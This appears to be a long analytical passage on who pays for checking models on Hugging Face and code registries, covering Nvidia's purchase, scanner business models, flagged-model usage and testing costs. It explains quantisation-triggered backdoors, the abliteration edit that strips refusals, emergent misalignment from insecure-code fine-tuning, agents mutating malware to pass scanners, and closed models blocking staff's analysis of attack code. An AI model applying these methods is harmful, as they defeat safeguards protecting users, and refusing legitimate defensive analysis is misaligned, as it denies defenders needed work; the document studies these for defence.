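Hugging Face earns most of its income from companies. They pay for cloud services, including private versions of the hub and managed machines for running models, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*. The free public hub attracts these customers. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's $13 billion Hugging Face bet reveals Jensen Huang's vision*, puts revenue at roughly $150 million a year and reports that the company has said it is nearing profitability. More than 200,000 companies use the platform, though most probably pay little.

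Storage is one of the costs of giving the rest away. The GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Faisal, or about 26 times the size of PyPI's entire archive. Automatic scanning costs Hugging Face much less, partly because outside companies do some of it. Having people review each of the hub's 3 million models for 15 minutes, at $100 an hour, would cost $75 million, or half a year's revenue, and no company in that position would volunteer to spend it.

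Hugging Face loses trust and attracts bad press when it misses malware, since the victims are its users and some of them work for its customers. It therefore has good reason to act quickly once somebody publishes a finding, as it did in November. It has less reason to search for problems nobody has noticed, and in most places the law requires it to act only after a complaint.

Hugging Face has even less commercial incentive to check models when the harm falls on outsiders. Someone who downloads an abliterated model to write ransomware, or an image editor to undress a classmate, wants the model to do this and will not complain. The victims may never have heard of Hugging Face, and they are not customers who could leave. Civitai banned models of real people only after pressure from its payment processors, which could withdraw their service. Hugging Face's corporate customers could presumably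 apply similar pressure, but they have less reason to notice the harm.

GitHub also earns its money from companies that pay for private code hosting and security tools. Many of them build products from npm packages, so an outbreak like Shai-Hulud harms GitHub's customers. This may be why GitHub pays for a scanner and reviewers even though npm's public packages bring in no money. Competition gives it little reason to do so, because JavaScript developers who lose faith in npm have no comparable registry to move to.

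The Python Software Foundation has no shareholders, and each extra free project on PyPI adds to its costs and brings no income. It is therefore under no commercial pressure to keep a harmful but popular upload. But it can't pay many reviewers, and it depends on grants and outside researchers. Its donors include Amazon and Google, which use Python so heavily that a safer PyPI is probably worth the price to each of them, even though everyone else benefits for free.

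### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times the hub's yearly revenue. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, and it had raised $395 million since its founding, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

At that price, Nvidia is presumably buying more than a cloud business. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies, several of which are developing their own chips. He argues that cheap, plentiful models would create many smaller customers who all need chips. If he is right, Nvidia gains whenever another company starts running open models, whether or not anyone has checked them. However, repeated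 incidents that frightened companies away from open models would cost Nvidia far more than they would have cost an independent Hugging Face. Nvidia also has more money to spend on checking.

Naveen Chhabra of the research firm Forrester told Axios that Nvidia would also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular, weeks before the news reports it. Deutscher quotes him as saying this would help the company decide what its next chips should do.

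According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million offer from Nvidia, reportedly to avoid having a single dominant investor. Its 2023 investors included Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. They will receive part of the purchase price and will no longer have a stake in the hub.

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the deal to buy Hugging Face, he wrote that it would continue to host open models from every developer and support competing chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks the pledges, counts four. Three are in the company's filing with the US financial regulator, but the one about not requiring Nvidia hardware rests on Huang's own statement. His statements depend on his keeping his position, which has not been secure. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still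 Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that he left the chief executive's post on 12 November and resumed it on 1 December.

All four pledges are about openness rather than checking uploads. Huang came closest to mentioning checks when he wrote that Nvidia's infrastructure and engineering "can help improve" the platform's safety and model evaluation, but he gave no sum or date. One pledge could make moderation harder. Inside the Suits words it as a promise that anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and the uploader of an abliterated model could cite that promise to a moderator.

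Critics have mostly questioned whether the hub will remain neutral. Techzine reports that several observers doubted it could under Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that open models run on. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and a way to hurt rivals. Nvidia would also moderate a site where its own models compete with everyone else's. It has published more than 500 models there, and Huang calls the company the largest contributor of open models and data.

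Nvidia argues that favouritism would be bad business. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* quotes Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, who says the company is "incentivized and motivated" to keep the hub neutral because the number of developers can grow only if they trust it. Stanciuc also considers neutrality a big reason for the hub's popularity. How much this incentive protects users depends on how easily they could leave. Anyone can copy model files to another site, but much software fetches models from Hugging Face by name, and somebody would have to change each program.

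If rivals stop trusting the hub, they may build their own. An analyst in ITPro's *Nvidia's Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers* expects them to consider investing more in independent model repositories. Several large hubs would guard against favouritism, but each would need its own scanning and moderators. Uploaders banned from one hub could also move to another, as happened when Civitai tightened its rules.

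The deal had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes reports that the companies still aim to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. It also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said Nvidia's leadership changes had not derailed the deal. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employee retention.

### Why scanner companies work for free

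Scanning public models costs a security company relatively little, since even a slow scanner like DITTO can scan thousands of files in half a day. In return, the company gets its name on pages that millions of developers visit, real malicious files it can use to improve its product, and discoveries to write about.

Scanner companies can publish results for free and earn money by selling related services to businesses. When Protect AI announced its partnership with Hugging Face in October 2024, it offered free scans of every public model and a public database of the results, called Insights DB. It sells Guardian, the scanner it uses, to companies that want to block any model that fails a check before it reaches their live systems. Protect AI also pays outsiders who report unknown flaws, and says that findings from this community of more than 15,000 people help Guardian detect new threats.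 *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at Socket, another security company. Anyone with a free account can read Socket's results for a Hugging Face model, but only companies on its enterprise plan can have their software look up the results automatically.

The free service gives a warning that a hobbyist has to look up on a web page and interpret, while the paid service lets a bank's system refuse the file automatically. This is a workable way to finance a public good, because the company sells the private service and treats the public one as advertising. But it leaves the people with the least expertise to do the most work themselves.

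Companies that check models for publicity benefit more from some kinds of checking than others. A trojan hidden in a model with a famous name makes a better story than a fine-tune that has lost some of its refusals, even if far more people use the fine-tune. Large totals also get attention, as Protect AI's 352,000 "issues" did. Nobody pays to reduce false alarms on the free pages, because they waste other people's time. Users learned how unreliable the hub's pickle warnings were partly because JFrog, a competitor, had something to gain by measuring them.

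A company could end its free scans at any time if they stopped paying for themselves. Neither Protect AI nor Socket promised in its announcement to continue them for any particular period. Old results would remain visible for a while, but the company would not scan new models or new versions of old ones, and many users would not notice. Scanner companies can also change owners. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Protect AI in 2025, though Insights DB was still available in January 2026.

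If one company stopped scanning, Hugging Face would still have scans, because it runs its own antivirus and pickle checks and other partners would continue. PyPI depends much more on outsiders, who find most of its malware, but it has many of them, including companies that compete to report first. The larger danger for both sites is that the whole industry could lose interest at the same time, for example if customers stopped buying this kind of security or if reports of malicious packages became too common to attract publicity. Vu and colleagues advised people who build detection tools not to expect volunteer administrators to run them, and to plan on long-term cooperation with a registry. Toolmakers can follow that advice more easily while their reports still attract publicity.

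### Companies that choose models for others

An intermediary that offers a small selection of models can check each one. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer catalogues of models that customers can run on rented machines. The providers earn money from the machines, and corporate customers often choose a catalogue because they expect somebody to have vetted it. Microsoft said in 2025 that it scans the most prominent models in its Azure catalogue for malware, known security flaws, hidden code and signs of tampering, and marks the ones it has scanned. These are mainly checks on files, which might not reveal a backdoor trained into the weights. Nvidia's NGC catalogue provides stronger evidence of origin, because Nvidia signs all of its own models there.

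Many large companies keep a mirror, an internal store that fetches a model from the hub once and then supplies that copy to all employees. JFrog sells software for this. The company decides what to check, and the easiest rules concern facts that a program can read without judging anyone's intentions, such as the file format, the licence and whether the publisher is on an approved list. A mirror also keeps out later changes until the company refreshes its copy. A company that had copied Mir2k's models before the malicious templates arrived would have kept the harmless templates, and although the trojan would still have been inside the file, nothing would have launched it.

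Makers of quantised copies, such as Unsloth, mostly check whether a conversion works, because a badly converted model gives poor answers and users' complaints hurt the maker's reputation. This has given Unsloth a reason to find and correct mistakes in the chat templates and settings of several well-known models, including some that the original developers had missed. Quantisers gain little by looking for a backdoor planted by the original developer, because users would not notice it. Users' trust in a few well-known makers also creates a risk, because an attacker who took over one of their accounts could replace files that thousands of people download.

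Intermediaries fit Calabresi's rule better than the hubs do, because they choose the models and lose customers or reputation if they choose badly. But vetting is only worthwhile for models that many customers want, and few models on Hugging Face are that popular. People who use less popular models have to rely on the hub's labels or check for themselves.

### What users do with flagged models

The first person harmed by malware in a model is usually whoever runs it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) examined what developers do with models that a scanner has already flagged. The study used 16,977 models from Insights DB as of January 2026. The scanner had flagged them for one of three reasons: code that could run when the file was opened, code that could run when the model was used, or a hidden change to the network's structure that a trigger could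 activate.

The researchers then searched for the models' exact names in public code on GitHub and in the code of Hugging Face Spaces. They also looked for models fine-tuned from flagged ones, using the tags that publishers add to a fork's page.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, 21,313 mentions |
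| Software packages built from those repositories | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. People who install one may never learn which model it contains. One flagged model, a small classifier that labels text as positive or negative, appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads and was mentioned in 449 GitHub repositories, including that of Activepieces, an office automation tool also available as container images. Developers had built 82 Spaces with it and fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors, and the scanners had not examined most of them.

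To see how programmers use flagged models, the researchers narrowed the sample to 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder so that the same usage would look alike across projects. They then converted each file into a graph that records which values pass into which functions and which conditions control each step. For each machine-learning library, a search program found the 50 most common patterns in the graphs that involved the placeholder. Of the 809 patterns it found, 195 remained after the researchers removed those that were only parts of larger ones.

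They sorted these patterns into four kinds:

- The code passes the model's name straight to the function that downloads or loads it.
- The code first stores the name in a variable, which the researchers found across 12 libraries, more than any other kind.
- The name goes through a helper function that the developer wrote. This was rare.
- The code loads the model only if some condition holds, such as there being no saved copy on the disk.

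None of the patterns checked the model's identity or integrity, for example by comparing a checksum or verifying a signature. Their conditions only determined which model to load, or when.

The researchers also looked for actual exposure. For 289 of the models, they found 554 places where code loaded the model by a route relevant to the scanner's warning, and 553 of these had no safeguard in force against the kind of attack the warning described. Of the 553, 533 involved pickle files. In 272 of the pickle cases, the developer had used a loading function that, according to the study, offers no safeguard, so changing its settings would not have helped. In the other 261, the developer had left an available safeguard unset or turned it off.

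The 5,040 repositories include many that never put a flagged model to real use, because the researchers excluded test files only when they studied coding patterns. This makes the developers look somewhat better. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny test model from Hugging Face, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, mostly in automatic checks that other software works. The totals include other test models too. A mention also doesn't prove that the program ever loads the model, and the total counts a student's exercise the same as a commercial product. However, the search missed programs that build a model's name while running or read it from a settings file.

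A flag is weak evidence that a model is malicious. The researchers relied on Guardian, which flags harmless code along with hostile code, and other researchers found that nearly all the hub's pickle warnings they checked were false alarms. Most of the 5,040 repositories therefore probably use harmless models carelessly. This is still risky, because the same code would load a hostile file if an attacker took over the publisher's account.

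The study shows that checks are not routine among people who use flagged models, but it doesn't measure how common they are among developers in general. Its search for the most frequent patterns could not find a precaution that only a few developers take. It also covered only code containing a flagged model, which leaves out developers who read the warning and chose a different one. Other companies may check models in a mirror, which a study of Python files would miss.

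Some of the 261 cases may also be safer than they look. The study counts code as unprotected if it calls PyTorch's loading function without requesting restrictions. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has applied those restrictions by default, so the same code is much safer with a recent version. By changing one default, PyTorch's maintainers protected many people who had taken no precautions, the kind of change called for under Calabresi's rule.

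Nguyen and colleagues describe a mismatch in responsibility. The libraries provide safeguards but often make them optional. Hugging Face advises users to choose trusted sources, read the repository's code and pin an exact version, but does not enforce any of this. The scanner's warning appears on a web page, and the code a developer writes to load the model does not check it. Warnings about software packages reach developers more directly. Commands such as npm audit and pip-audit compare a project's packages with lists of known flaws, and GitHub's Dependabot alerts the owner. The researchers found nothing equivalent for models.

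A developer who ignores a warning may be acting sensibly, because many warnings are false and the expected loss is small. But part of the loss falls on people who install a container image or visit a Space that uses the model. They did not choose the model and have no practical way to inspect it. Hugging Face shares the risk from Spaces, since their code runs on its machines.

The study suggests an easier place to put a check. Six of the libraries, including Keras, TensorFlow and the Ultralytics software for YOLO models, repeatedly fetch models through the same few download functions, which Hugging Face maintains. The study proposes that these functions warn users, or ask for their approval, when they request a flagged model. This would reach people who never open a model's page, but it would also expose them to the scanners' errors. A warning on every file that the hub labels "caution" would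 appear for a third of the pickle files in popular repositories, and developers would soon switch it off.

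## Whether the cost of checking grows with models and forks

A check inside the download software would run every time someone fetched a model, but the hub would need to examine each file only once. Some checking costs grow with the number of users and others with the number of models. For a year of uploads, the total is roughly

total cost = *sG* + *rA* + *bM* + *uK*

*G* is the amount of new data in gigabytes, and *s* is the cost of scanning one gigabyte. People review *A* alerts at a cost of *r* each. *M* models need their own behavioural test, at a cost of *b* per test. Downloaders do *K* checks for themselves, at a cost of *u* each.

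theCUBE Research reports that Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million public model repositories to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, or about 900,000 a year at that pace. The table applies the formula to those 900,000 models. Every other figure in it is an assumption, including $100 an hour for a person's time.

| Cost | Grows with | Assumed amount in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine scanning | New data | 5 GB per model at $0.003 per GB | $13,500 |
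| Human review | Alerts | 0.24% of models flagged, 15 minutes each | $54,000 |
| Behavioural tests | Distinct models | One $100 refusal test per model | $90 million |
| Checks by downloaders | Users | One 15-minute check by a tenth of 18 million users | $45 million |

Scanning accounts for about 0.01% of the total. Human review also costs little here, but only because the assumed false-positive rate is low. When malware is rare, the number of alerts is close to the false-positive rate times the number of uploads. If uploads double, the false-positive rate has to halve to keep the reviewers' workload the same. A hub can avoid this review by showing users unreviewed alerts, as Hugging Face does, but that only moves the work to the last row of the table.

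Automation can greatly reduce the two large costs. Computing accounts for only about 30 cents of the $100 cost of a refusal test, so testing all 900,000 models would cost $270,000 if software did the whole job. That cost would still double if the number of models doubled, but a company with Hugging Face's revenue could pay it. More thorough tests would remain expensive, because running an exploit benchmark on a single model takes thousands of dollars of computing.

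Downloaders mostly repeat one another's checks, so they can share a result instead. In one month of 2025, Protect AI answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face for scan results, taking about 8 milliseconds for each. That was about 50 requests for every model version it had ever scanned.

### How much data a scanner has to read

Düzgün's search for malicious GGUF files shows how well scanning scales. Faisal reports that the hub's GGUF repositories hold 2.56 petabytes of weights. At an assumed 1 GB a second, one machine could read all of that in about 30 days, and 30 machines could read it in about one day.

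A scanner can check GGUF files for hidden instructions and attached programs without reading most of the data. The chat template and the details needed to calculate where the weights end are both near the start of the file, so the scanner can read those and check whether the file is longer than it should be. If each of the 226,310 GGUF repositories had five files and the scanner read 10 MB of each, it would read about 11 terabytes, or 0.4% of the total.

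A scanner that saves time by reading only part of a file can miss malware if it reads the wrong part. The Mir2k account put about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan in one of its files, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing suspicious. In the other file, the account compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. Calculating where the weights should end reveals the extra data in both files.

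Comparing checksums takes even less reading. KIberblick identified the malicious copy on Ollama by requesting only its manifest, without downloading the model.

Skipping the weights leaves a gap. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights. Reading all 2.56 petabytes would not necessarily reveal such malware, because those digits look close to random in any model. But the attacker would also need another program on the victim's computer to extract the malware and run it.

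Scanners also have to handle new versions, and by April 2025 Protect AI had scanned about three per repository. Changing one word of a GGUF file's chat template changes the checksum of the whole file, so a scanner that relies on that checksum would treat several gigabytes as new. A scanner could instead keep a separate checksum for the weights and, if that checksum hasn't changed, re-examine only the rest of the file. The template is worth re-examining each time, since Mir2k rewrote its templates twice in one day.

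### Family trees

The cost of behavioural tests depends on how many models differ substantially from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the families of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the labels uploaders add to name a fork's parent. One of the smaller trees starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tunes. The remaining 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes.

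Across the hub, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. About one fine-tune in five (40,922) came from a model that was itself a fine-tune, and 10,965 had at least three rounds of fine-tuning behind them. The longest chains run to nearly 40 generations. The study also counted 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tune, although a few very popular base models account for most of these pairs.

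Comparing a fork only with its immediate parent can miss changes that add up over generations. Suppose a tester accepts any fork whose refusal rate on harmful requests is at most two percentage points below its parent's. Twenty generations of forks could each pass, and the last could refuse 40 points less often than the original model. Comparing every fork with the original avoids this problem and requires no extra tests.

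Forks also come with less documentation. On average, the description on a fork's page is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of forks have text that the training software generated. In 15% of the recorded parent-child pairs, the fork had a different licence from its parent. The fork's licence was usually less restrictive, and the change sometimes went against the parent's terms. A program can find these licence differences by comparing the two labels.

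The trees include only the parents that uploaders recorded. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives but over 200,000 models with a Qwen tag. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face reported that week. Missing labels probably explain some of these differences, but a Qwen tag may mean only that a model uses Qwen's design, and Alibaba may be counting forks on ModelScope, its own hub. To check an unlabeled fork, a tester first has to find its parent, perhaps by using a program to compare some of the fork's weights with those of popular base models.

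About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, according to the report quoted by Constellation Research. Testing each one would cost about $20,000 a day at $100 per test, or about $2 million a day at $10,000 per test.

### Testing only the models people use

Downloads are much more concentrated than uploads. Hugging Face reported in March that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Testing all 200 thoroughly would cost $2 million, assuming $10,000 each. The AI Wire reported that by August, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. That is about 44,000 models, and a $100 test of each would cost $4.4 million.

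The list of most popular models also changes slowly. None of the 25 most downloaded dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. A test of an old model stays valid as long as its files don't change. Most of these models are probably small, since models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and small models take little compute to run.

However, downloads are a poor measure of possible harm. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, many of them presumably by automated systems. It turns sentences into lists of numbers for search, so it cannot write ransomware or make fake nudes. The abliterated models that people download for attacks are much less popular. The unpopular 98.5% of repositories also get a lot of use in total, about 80 million downloads a year assuming the hub serves 10 billion.

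A list of popular models also misses new uploads, where attackers are most active. The fake OpenAI model of May 2026 would not have been on it. Hugging Face says interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A tester who starts once a model is popular and takes three weeks, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, will miss much of that period.

### One base model and 1,000 forks

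Testing one model thoroughly and its forks more cheaply can save a great deal of money. In a hypothetical example, a base model has 1,000 forks, of which 600 are quantised copies, 300 are adapters and 100 are fine-tunes. A full test costs $10,000, a short test costs $100, and confirming that a copy matches the original costs $1.

| Which models get which test | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
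| Full test for all 1,001 models | 1,001 × $10,000 | $10,010,000 |
| Full test for the base, $1 for each copy, $100 for each adapter and fine-tune | $10,000 + $600 + $40,000 | $50,600 |
| The same, but with a full test for each fine-tune | $10,000 + $600 + $30,000 + $1,000,000 | $1,040,600 |
| The same, but with a full test for each adapter too | $10,000 + $600 + $4,000,000 | $4,010,600 |

The cheapest plan costs about 0.5% as much as testing everything. Most of that saving disappears if fine-tunes need full tests, because the total then depends almost entirely on the number of fine-tunes.

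The $1 price is plausible for the computing. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 quantised files from seven uploaders with the original model, running each on about 250,000 tokens of text that included code, conversations and long documents. At the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, that is about 25 cents a file. The price leaves out the work of setting up the comparison, which a tester does once for each base model.

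The assumed proportion of copies may be too high. GGUF conversions make up 19% of Qwen's recorded derivatives, although there are other quantised formats. If only 190 of the 1,000 forks were copies and the other 810 needed full tests, the total cost would be $8.1 million.

### What the cheap tests would miss

The comparison of copies relies on KL divergence, which measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. If the original gives token *x* the probability *P(x)* and the copy gives it *Q(x)*, the divergence is

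*D* = Σ *P(x)* ln(*P(x)* / *Q(x)*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037. The tester averages this over the whole text, so a lower average means a more faithful copy.

Averaging divergence over ordinary text can hide a planted backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the text, the backdoor adds nothing to the average. Even if the trigger does appear and causes a divergence of 5 at each of ten tokens, the average over 250,000 tokens rises by only 0.0002, which ordinary rounding would probably hide. Testing with plain text also skips the chat template, so a program has to compare the template with the original model's separately.

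Repeating the conversion is a stricter check, because an identical file shows that the uploader added nothing. Some conversion methods use a sample text to decide which weights to store most precisely, so the tester would need that text too.

But an exact match is not enough if the fault lies in the base model. Kazuki Egashira and his colleagues showed in 2024 how an attacker can exploit the rounding done in quantisation. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out, for every weight, the range of values that would round to the same number. The attacker then trains the misbehaviour out of the full-precision model while keeping each weight inside its range. The published model behaves well, but quantising it brings the misbehaviour back. The base model would pass its $10,000 test, and every faithful copy would pass the $1 check if that check only repeated the conversion.

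The tester has to run the quantised model itself to catch this. Many of the 600 copies will use the same few settings, so testing one copy per setting would cover most of them. At $100 a test, testing 30 settings would add $3,000 to the total.

The $100 refusal test would catch a fine-tune that had accidentally lost its safeguards, but not a backdoor, a loss of accuracy on medical questions, or a new ability to write exploits. Even the full test of the base model would probably miss a carefully hidden backdoor, which the forks would then inherit.

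### Why a small change in weights can have wide effects

Testers can't reliably choose a test for a fork by how much its weights differ from its parent's, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on whether the model refuses requests.

Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, often several thousand long, that represents the text so far. The part of a model that Arditi and his colleagues linked to refusals is a single direction in this space. Call it *r*, a vector of length one. Abliteration replaces each weight matrix *W* that adds to the shared list with

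*W*′ = *W* − *r r*ᵀ*W*

The edit subtracts whatever each matrix would have added along *r*, so no layer can add anything in that direction, and the model largely stops refusing on any topic. If the list has 4,096 numbers and a matrix's values are spread evenly over all directions, the edit changes the matrix by only about 1.6%. An adapter can make the same change, which is one reason to test adapters as thoroughly as fine-tunes.

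Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also have effects far outside it. Jan Betley and his colleagues found in 2025 that training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, which the original model never did. A tester who knew the fork was for coding would probably have tested it only on code.

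Software usually has boundaries that limit the effects of a change. If a programmer edits one function, a reviewer can find every place that calls it. In a language model, most of the weights help process every word, and a round of training usually changes all of them slightly. A list of the differences between two versions may therefore contain billions of tiny changes, with no indication of which one is important.

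### How versions and dependencies add to package checks

Packages also come in many versions, but a reviewer can usually read just the lines that changed in each new version. The work of checking them therefore grows with the amount of new code, whereas reviewers have to rerun the whole test on a fine-tuned model.

Reviewing only the changes can miss problems. A new line may be harmful only in combination with existing code. It may also add a dependency (another package that the software needs), bringing in thousands of lines that do not appear in the list of changes.

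Dependencies multiply work for users more than for registries. A registry needs to check each version of a package once, however many other packages rely on it. A company with 500 dependencies that each publish one update a month would spend 125 hours a month reading the changes, assuming 15 minutes per update. Every other company that uses the same packages would repeat the work. Very few companies do this reading, so users rely on registries and security companies.

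Combining models also multiplies the number of things to check. The 300 adapters in the example can form 44,850 pairs, and two adapters that behave well separately may behave badly together. Packages can also interact badly, but reviewers can read the code of both and see how they exchange data.

When a maintainer fixes a widely used package, the projects that depend on it can install the new version, but fixing a base model does not change its existing forks. Each fork contains a changed copy of the old weights or, if it is an adapter, was trained to work with them. The uploader of each fine-tune would have to train it again, and many uploaders will have lost interest by then. This matters for the 419 fine-tunes that Nguyen and colleagues traced to flagged models.

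### AI agents and language-model triage

AI lowers the cost of attacking as well as checking. ThreatRoundup's account of the ARTEX agent shows that one agent can publish several kinds of malicious repository in an afternoon. If an attacker had an agent produce 1,000 different malicious uploads a day for 10 cents each, the attacker would pay $100 a day, while a hub that had people spend 15 minutes on each would pay $25,000. If the agent rewrote the code for every upload, reviewers could not handle thousands of copies in one decision, and checksum lists would not help.

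Language models can reduce the cost of review even further. On the imaginary hub with 100,000 pickle files, the staff time to review alerts would cost about $718,000 with PickleScan and about $17,800 with DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner that uses a language model as the judge. Qin and colleagues do not give the cost of running the language model, but at a third of a cent per file, which is what *MalTotal* spent per GitHub repository, it would add about $300.

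Even with these savings, a person must review every remaining alert. To keep up with 1,000 malicious uploads a day, a hub would have to quarantine the files the language model flags and let people correct the mistakes. The number of mistakes looks manageable. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 repositories a day. If 9.3% of them contain pickle files, with ten files each, as in the sample of popular repositories, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean about 17 wrongly quarantined files a day, which would take about four hours to review. More malicious uploads would add little to this work, because nearly all the extra alerts would be correct.

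The accuracy figures come from attacks that researchers already knew about. An attacker can run a public scanner privately and have an agent change a file until it passes. A hub would also need to choose its language model carefully and apply the same kind of triage to every file that can run, not only pickle files.

Language models help less with behavioural tests. They can already grade a fork's answers, which removes much of the staff cost of a refusal test, but just as many models still need testing. Agents can also produce fine-tunes, and if that becomes common, the number of distinct models will grow faster than the number of people making them.

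Agents have begun to download models too. The AI Wire reports that coding agents now call the hub directly, and that Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 44.4% of this traffic in July 2026. An agent that fetches a model by name may never see the warnings on the model's page. But the agent's developers could make it look up the scan results and verify the signature on every download, which a human user would rarely do.

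After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. They completed the analysis with a quantised copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A hub that used a closed model for routine triage could have the same problem, and would then need either special access from the developer or an open model that it had checked itself.
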